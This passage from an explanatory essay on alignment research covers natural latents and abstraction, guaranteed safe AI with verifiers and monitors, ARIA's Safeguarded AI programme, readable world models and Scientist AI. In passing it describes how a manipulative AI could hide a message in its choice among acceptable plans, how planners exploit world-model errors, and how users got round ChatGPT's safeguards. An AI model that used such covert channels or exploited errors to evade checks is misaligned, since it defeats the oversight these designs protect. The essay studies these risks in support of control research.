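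Another proposal, *ELK contest submission*, makes the AI predict the next video images from the reporter's answers. A reporter that only simulates a person would discard information needed for prediction, so training should favour the direct translator. However, this makes the reporter a concept bottleneck. Predictions would be less accurate where human terms are too few, and extra information could leak into the answers.

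### Natural latents

All these methods search for a translation that might not exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that one must exist under certain conditions. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that the value of her latent can be worked out from the value of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

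One condition is *mediation*, which requires the two parts to be independent given the latent $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Everything that one part reveals about the other is then contained in $\Lambda$. The other condition is *redundancy*, which requires that each part be enough to recover the latent:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that satisfies both conditions is *natural*. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate it precisely, and once the temperature is known, the particles in one chunk give almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

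For a simplified drawer, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the left and right halves of its front, each with its own scratches:

| Candidate latent | Halves independent given it? | Recoverable from each half? |
|---|---|---|
| How far out the drawer is | yes | yes |
| How far out it is, plus the scratches on the left half | yes | no |
| Whether it is open or shut | no, because both halves still share the exact distance | yes |

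The central theorem is that if one latent satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, the first determines the second. This holds because anything recoverable from each half of the data separately is information the halves share, and the mediating latent contains all such information. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates, so if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's determines it.

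They also prove the converse. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once $X_1$ is known, learning it again reveals nothing more about $X_2$. He could equally use $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be translatable in both cases, it must be recoverable from either part, which is the redundancy condition. If her latent includes the scratches on the left half and Bob's is only the distance, no translation can recover the scratches.

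The distance is the only natural latent in the table, but the goal open(middle) is still translatable because it satisfies redundancy. The central theorem requires nothing else of the latent being translated. It does not guarantee that a goal about a single scratch can be translated, even though an owner may care about the scratch.

### What the theorem leaves open

Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. If mediation fails by at most $\varepsilon_{med}$, and each part leaves at most $\varepsilon_{red}$ of uncertainty about the second latent, then the first latent leaves at most $\varepsilon_{med} + 2\varepsilon_{red}$ of uncertainty about the second. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and flips it another 1,000 times. Every bias is equally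 likely at the start. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result. The flips are independent given the bias, so $\varepsilon_{med}$ is zero and the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6% of the range. For those coins the result is close to 50/50, and for most others it is almost certain. The errors in a translated goal could be just as concentrated. A small average error gives little protection if an agent looks for situations where the translation fails, as policies do when they exploit the errors of a success classifier.

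The choice of parts also matters. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are images from two cameras, a latent that can be recovered from each image describes how the drawer looks, so good photographs placed in front of the cameras could produce the same latent value as the real drawer. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two halves of the drawer, the latent is the drawer's actual position. But Alice and Bob then have to agree on what counts as the left half of the drawer, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Wentworth and Lorell assume this agreement. They also note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, which is hard.

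The theorem also does not limit how complicated the translation is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers the possibility that a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit in the AI. The theorem does not rule this out, because such a translation would still be a function of the AI's latent.

### Which human concepts qualify?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the broader claim that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. As some evidence for it, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. Neural networks also contain many patterns that people can interpret, and different networks often develop similar ones.

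The worked examples are much narrower than the claim. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that Wentworth and Lorell usually discuss gases, dogs, trees and coins, and rarely anything like friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes working through a fixed list of examples, including oranges, a particular ball, a particular dog, monogamy and consciousness. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell intend to check their mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, so they may not reach concepts like monogamy for some time.

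Commenters on the test suite doubt that even simpler concepts would pass. Rocking chairs, bar stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, and a mind without a body might have no reason to group them. Honesty may be an even harder concept to share. An ant trap gets ants to carry poison home as food, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. An ambush in wartime seems different from luring enemies with a white flag, although both deceive. The concept of honesty seems to depend on who counts as a partner in communication and on which kinds of deception people condemn, and a powerful AI might not make the same distinctions.

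Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related objection in a comment on Wentworth's 2024 essay. He would not be surprised to find a thought about electrons in an AI, but he expects less overlap for concepts about actions. He expects the least for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" and "appealing" are reflective, while "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" are not. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, so they would be among the concepts least likely to have a match in an AI.

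Wentworth grants in reply that an AI will not apply the concept "easy to understand" to itself as a person would, but argues that it may still need the concept to predict people. Designers could then refer to the concept in the AI's model of people without assuming that the AI cares about it. Another commenter argues similarly that anything that has to predict human behaviour will probably represent human values somewhere. This seems right for systems that learn from human writing, but even if the model contains the concept, someone still has to find it among the alternatives and make it the objective.

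Charlie Steiner has argued that the trouble with natural abstractions is that there are too many of them. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that they are not all equally natural, and that a concept is more natural if more of the efficient ways of learning about the world favour it. This helps only if the concepts people want are among the most natural. Carbon probably is, but it is less clear that "the kind of honesty we expect from a colleague" is more natural than similar concepts.

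Concepts also depend on the senses. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for almost any concept, one could build an observer of the same world whose sensors would keep it from ever forming that concept. A system that cannot detect colour, for example, will have no concept of blue. This argument is compatible with the theorem, which applies only to agents that already make the same predictions about the same parts of the world. But it weakens the broader hypothesis, especially for robots whose sensors differ greatly from human eyes and ears.

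A comment on an earlier exposition, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), questions whether concepts should be judged by how well they summarize many details. Pushing one tooth of a gear turns the whole gear, and saying "stop" makes other people stop, so these concepts are useful because of what an agent can do with them. A concept that summarizes well is often useful for acting too, but a goal usually concerns what an agent can change.

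### Does the agent have to think in our terms?

Wentworth's essay describes what would follow if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed badly. An AI would be unable to represent instructions faithfully. If it cared about humans, it would care about its own version of "humans", and tools for reading its model would find only rough correlations. Wentworth gives this scenario a probability of about 10–20%.

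The discussion under the essay uses the extreme case of an AI that simulates the whole world in terms of quantum fields. One commenter sees no problem, because such an AI could still predict whether people would say something is part of "the company" and act accordingly. Wentworth answers that an AI told to improve a company in ways we would accept will pursue that goal as the AI represents it. In unfamiliar conditions, its concepts of "company" and "accept" may differ from ours.

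Another participant says the AI's choice of concepts makes no difference as long as a person is there to approve or object, because the AI is then predicting a real physical system. Once nobody is there, "would a person accept this?" becomes a hypothetical question, and the AI has to answer it with whatever substitute for the person it learned in training. The commenter on the other side replies that somebody could always be present, and that the problem is the ordinary one of getting a trained system to work in new conditions.

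A further objection is that an AI that cannot understand human concepts cannot use human science either. It would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments, which would give people a long time to switch it off. An AI that can read our textbooks can probably learn what we value too. This is a good argument against a total mismatch, particularly now that language models discuss both electrons and friendship fluently, but a weaker one against a partial mismatch. Another comment on the essay argues that an AI could understand people well and still plan with a different model, because predicting much more accurately than humans do requires different concepts.

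In that case, the AI could use our concepts in conversation but would choose its actions using others. Asking it to predict our approval would not solve this, because ARC's human simulator also reports what a person would say about an outcome. Experimenters could test the AI's substitute for the missing person by letting it act alone and having people judge the results afterwards, but only on outcomes that people can judge.

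## Could powerful AI be governed through a world model that people can audit?

One way to govern an AI with unfamiliar concepts is to let it plan in any terms but check its plan separately, in a world model that people have audited. The plan goes ahead only if the check shows that it is acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named this family of proposals and defined its three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's output. A *safety specification* states, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that, according to the model, the output meets the specification.

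The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that covers every case. Weaker guarantees put an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or give an estimate that approaches such a limit as the system gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because testing can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

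In guaranteed safe AI, the AI that proposes the plan can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because checking the plan does not require explaining why the network chose it. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of chess can check that a program's move is legal without knowing why the program made it.

### A proof about a drawer and a glass

Suppose a glass stands 10 cm in front of the middle drawer, each pull moves the drawer 2 cm, and the specification is that the drawer never touches the glass. Someone else in the kitchen might push the glass. Predicting when they will do so would require a model of their mind, but the world model can simply state a limit, such as that the glass moves at most 1 cm towards the drawer per pull. It assigns no probabilities within that limit. This is called *nondeterminism*, and it obliges the verifier to check every movement the limit allows.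 In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 3 cm per pull:

| Pulls | Drawer out by | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm | 7 cm |
| 2 | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| 3 | 6 cm | 1 cm |
| 4 | 8 cm | none, so contact is possible |

The verifier approves three pulls, which open the drawer, and refuses a fourth. If the person might move the glass 5 cm per pull, the verifier can approve only one pull, and the drawer stays nearly shut. If they might put the glass anywhere, the verifier can approve nothing. A wider limit on how far the person might move the glass is more likely to hold, but it lets the robot do less.

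The proof assumes that the 10 cm measurement is correct and that a pull never moves the drawer 4 cm. It covers only the glass. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification, but a specification about a glass does not make a child's hand in front of the drawer relevant, so the model does not have to include it.

They also show how doubts about the model can weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps is really safe with probability at least

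$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, that is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.001%. The hard part is knowing $\varepsilon$, because it has to hold in the situations that the AI's own plans lead to, and a planner may favour plans that appear to work only because the model is wrong. An error rate measured in ordinary operation could therefore be much too low.

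### How good do the model and the specification have to be?

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can read is at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics are at level 4. Programs written by a language model, like WorldCoder's, could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

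Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a rule in ordinary language. At level 7, the specification encodes everything people might want in every context. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula whose basic terms are neural networks. The drawer robot's goal is at this level when a learned detector decides whether open(middle drawer) is true. The detector's mistakes can make a proof at this level misleading. If the detector cannot distinguish the middle drawer from the top one, as Robometer largely could not, the verifier could prove that the robot will satisfy the formula and so approve opening the wrong drawer.

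Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure can stop tracking what people care about once an AI optimizes it. Part of their answer is that a system must be able to satisfy a specification completely, which is not true of many reward functions. Once the drawer is certain to miss the glass, the robot gains nothing by widening the gap. This reduces the pressure towards extreme behaviour, but the easiest way to satisfy a badly worded specification may still be harmful.

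They also respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They first reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI must carry out complicated plans reliably to be dangerous, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first reply is sound, but the second shows only that the AI would have an accurate model, which people might be unable to read. They concede this about human behaviour, since a model of people that was both readable and highly accurate would itself amount to a human-level AI. They therefore suggest modelling people nondeterministically.

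Accurate prediction is not enough for a safety argument. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose model has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To decide whether the car may keep driving as fog comes in, engineers need to know how fog affects the car's sensors and which of the conditions they tested still hold, but most predictive models do not represent those conditions.

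### The critics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Before the landing, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the rover's onboard software would not cause a failure. The proof did not cover the descent, or even whether a transistor might fail. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software verification would still leave roughly a 40% chance of failure.

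Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Human psychology may be even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, the modeller would have to know who will read it and what they will believe.

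Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that the three-part design moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. They might do better to spend that time listing what could go wrong and estimating how likely it is.

Advocates of the approach have replied in print that a model has to be right about the variables in the specification but can leave the rest open. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the exact temperature. Likewise, showing that a virus cannot infect people would not require simulating a patient. It would be enough to compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Each comparison would involve only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.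 The test would err on the side of caution, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulations but a weaker one to the complaint about missing knowledge, because the test requires a complete list of surface proteins and reliable predictions of how they bind. The test also covers only infection in humans, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass. A co-author of the original paper has defended a more modest plan, in which a biosafety board approves a list of DNA sequences and the synthesis machine provably makes nothing else. That seems much more achievable, but mainly because the board judges which sequences are safe and the proof only has to cover the machine.

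### Which tasks are left?

In their published reply, advocates concede that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They suggest using it for power grids, supply chains and research planning instead. One critic is frustrated that advocates cite narrow, well-understood tasks to argue that guarantees are feasible, but the dangers of very general AI to argue that they are necessary. The complaint is fair. The advocates' best response is that many narrow applications could together have a large effect, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do elsewhere.

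They also propose a safeguard against AIs clever enough to manipulate whoever reads their answers. People would accept an answer only with a proof that it is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. If 1,024 plans were equally acceptable, it could hide a 10-bit message in its choice among them. Requiring a unique answer works for some problems in mathematics and engineering, but most requests have many acceptable answers. A looser version limits how much information the choice can carry.

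Proofs about a plan can also be relied on only while the model remains accurate, so advocates want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. In one design, the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still take over safely during the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving that the main controller is safe in the long run. The guarantee always depended on the model being right, and the monitor tests this, so a critic goes too far in arguing that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection does suggest that "guaranteed" is a misleading name, and a researcher who works on the approach has said so too.

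A law could change which tasks justify the effort. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by another of the paper's co-authors, proposes banning human-level AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, like the ban on selling drugs without them. Regulators would then have to decide which world models and specifications to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues say only that collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk.

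### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in practice through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme originally planned to have advanced AI help run real systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on methods for applications by April 2025.

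Most of that plan has since changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI to write models and proofs. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director and the 2024 paper's lead author, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire those skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. It then dropped the second phase of work on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity, saying that AI progress had disproved the programme's hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

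Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The programme therefore now tests whether AI can make verification much less laborious, rather than directly testing whether audited world models can govern powerful AI.

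There are good reasons to expect that powerful AI could be governed this way. Ammann (2026) notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary language models wrote code with a valid proof for 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the proof language. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the language Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

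None of these results came from ARIA's programme, which has so far produced mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists finished and continuing theoretical work on topics such as world models built from networks of events. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now developing products with industrial partners. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. As of December 2026, ARIA still describes its main demonstrations as future work.

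This approach could succeed most easily in software. People designed the programming languages and processors, so a model of what a program does can be almost exact. The zlib specification fits in one sentence, and anyone who uses compressed files can see why it is right. A power grid is harder to model because it depends on weather and customers, and harder to specify because its operators would have to agree on what counts as acceptable.

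Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit those. One part of the programme is developing tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee many AI agents. Reviewers will need this help, because people judged even short formal specifications badly in Siu and colleagues' experiment. Another part of the programme studies how the people affected by a system can help set its acceptable risks, and how a regulator can be sure that a proof applies to the system under review. Ammann leaves open how much help people can safely take from AI that they do not fully trust.

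### A world model with no agent attached

Guaranteed safe AI puts a readable model between an agent and the world. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes building the model without the agent. People would read it to learn things nobody knows yet, such as how to align a powerful AI or how to interpret neural networks completely. Understanding the model would be demanding, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at the same time, but it should not require new philosophical discoveries.

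The argument that such a model can exist begins with the limits of human memory. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies and living bodies. They do this by *chunking*, which means breaking a thing into parts, understanding each part, and then treating that part as a unit. A biologist can think about organs without thinking about every cell, and an analyst can estimate how a recession will affect one company without first working out its effect on every other company. Ruthenis infers that the world must have a layered structure in which each layer is simple once the earlier ones are known. Wentworth and Lorell try to describe that structure mathematically in their work on natural latents.

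The proposal is to find the structure through compression. Suppose the rule for pulling a drawer takes 200 characters of code. A model of a cabinet with 30 drawers takes 6,000 characters if it has a separate rule for each drawer, but only 800 if it has one general rule and a 20-character line for each drawer. The shortest description includes each shared fact only once, so a program that searches for short descriptions will tend to discover general concepts like "drawer".

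A neural network might compress the same data into numbers that nobody can read. Ruthenis would prevent this by measuring length in a language that people can read, such as Python. The restriction looks severe, but a standard result about description length suggests that it costs little:

$$K_{\text{Python}}(x) \le K_L(x) + c_L$$

$K_L(x)$ is the length of the shortest program in language $L$ that reproduces the data $x$, and $c_L$ is the length of an interpreter for $L$ written in Python. $c_L$ stays the same as the data grow, however alien $L$ is.

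The result also reveals a weakness. A very short Python program may consist of an interpreter for $L$ followed by a long text in $L$, and a reader who knows only Python will understand at most the interpreter. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition of $L$ to build on familiar ideas in small steps, as a textbook does. A neural network would be a long definition because every parameter adds to its length. Ruthenis's expectation is plausible wherever the world has simple laws, but some facts may have no description shorter than a large table. The pronunciation of English place names could be one example, and the shortest model would then contain the table.

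Much of the method does not exist yet. One unsolved problem is how to recognize the same object in new data. A camera pixel that shows a drawer in one frame may show the gripper in the next, so the system cannot rely on each pixel always showing the same object. It has to learn some objects before it can recognize them, but to learn them it must already be able to tell which data belong together. Ruthenis describes work on this problem as barely begun, but optimistically estimates that the whole agenda could take three to five years. There is also a risk that any process powerful enough to produce the model might develop aims of its own.

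### Objections to the readable model

One commenter doubts that any language makes everything readable. Python is easier to read than C, but some Python programs are very hard to understand, and a shorter program is sometimes harder to follow than a longer one. Ruthenis replies that part of the hope is that modeling the universe does not require such programs. The agenda therefore depends on physics and biology as much as on programming. Compression also favors brevity over clarity, even in variable names. Ruthenis expects some of this but thinks practical adjustments could reduce it.

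Another commenter objects to the example of the human mind, because native speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and experienced scientists have a feel for promising research that they cannot explain. Ruthenis grants that people cannot fully interpret themselves, but points out that they can name, recall and reason with an enormous number of concepts, including all of science and technology. The commenter replies that science is a poor example of one mind's model because it is a collective effort. It contains only the results that people managed to explain to one another, and the individual steps that produced those results were often impossible to put into words.

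This reply seems right about how discoveries happen, but it weakens the agenda less than it first appears to. Ruthenis wants a process whose *output* is readable, and scientific papers show that unreadable thinking can produce readable results, though they don't show that everything useful an expert knows could be put into a paper.

A third worry is that a world model contains too many possible facts and inventions to list. Ruthenis answers that a model can store the parts and combine them on request. People can immediately imagine a triangular light bulb, for example, without having a stored concept of one. If finding the right combination takes judgement, a human operator can supply it. But the light bulb is an easy case because the request already describes the answer. Someone who asks for a cure for a disease does not know which parts to combine. Similarly, the rules of chess define every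 possible winning game, but a player still has to search for one. Using an AI to search for the right combination would reintroduce an agent.

Hatfield-Dodds raises a related problem for any plan to build AI that only answers questions. Somebody will turn it into an agent with a single program loop that repeatedly asks it which action would be best and has it write the answer as commands for a robot.

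### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also wants to separate understanding the world from acting in it. He and colleagues set out a design called Scientist AI in February 2025, and that June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. The system could help scientists directly or estimate whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm.

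Scientist AI is meant to keep many theories in play instead of settling on the best one. If $P(T \mid D)$ is the probability of theory $T$ given the data $D$, the probability that action $a$ causes harm is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Suppose the data make it 70% likely that the drawer that will not open is held by a latch and 30% likely that it is held by an interlock. A hard tug breaks the cabinet 2% of the time if there is a latch and 50% of the time if there is an interlock, so the overall risk is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 16.4%. With a limit of 5%, the system would block the tug, while a system that used only the more likely explanation would estimate the risk at 2% and allow it. An agent that kept only one program consistent with its record would also lack this protection.

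The sum usually has far too many terms to compute. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how neural networks called generative flow networks can learn to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability. More training should bring the samples closer to the correct distribution, so the guarantee improves with computing power. But it still depends on the system being able to express the right theory. AIXI-atomic, for example, could represent only universes made of classical atoms, so it would miss quantum physics even though it averaged over its theories perfectly.

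Readability plays a smaller part here than in Ruthenis's plan. The distribution over theories is stored in a neural network that people cannot read. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that training could favour theories that survive translation into ordinary language and back, which would let people read individual theories. An auditor could then check whether the theories make sense and whether the system gives reasonable weight to established scientific models, but would have to take the probabilities largely on trust.

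### What readability costs

If a readable model is much less useful than an opaque one, companies and governments will be tempted to use the opaque one. The commenter who raised the example of scientific intuition guessed, with huge uncertainty, that the loss in usefulness would be about four generations of GPT models, so a readable world model extracted from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. The commenter agreed with Ruthenis that understanding a superhuman model as well as people understand their own would yield a great deal of new knowledge, but thought this fell far short of competing with ordinary AI. Hatfield-Dodds likewise doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

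The penalty should be smaller for guaranteed safe AI, because the agent can find a plan with its own unreadable model and needs the readable one only to justify it. It still loses plans that would have worked but that nobody can prove safe, such as the fourth pull in the drawer example, which would almost always have been harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a system to combine a precise model of its machinery with a much looser one of the people around it. This limits the loss to the parts of the job that involve people, but those parts are most of the job for a robot in a kitchen or an AI that advises a government.

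Measurements exist only for much smaller worlds. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents that had to maintain and check a readable program did not score lower on average, though they used more computing power. But those games follow rules that a person designed.
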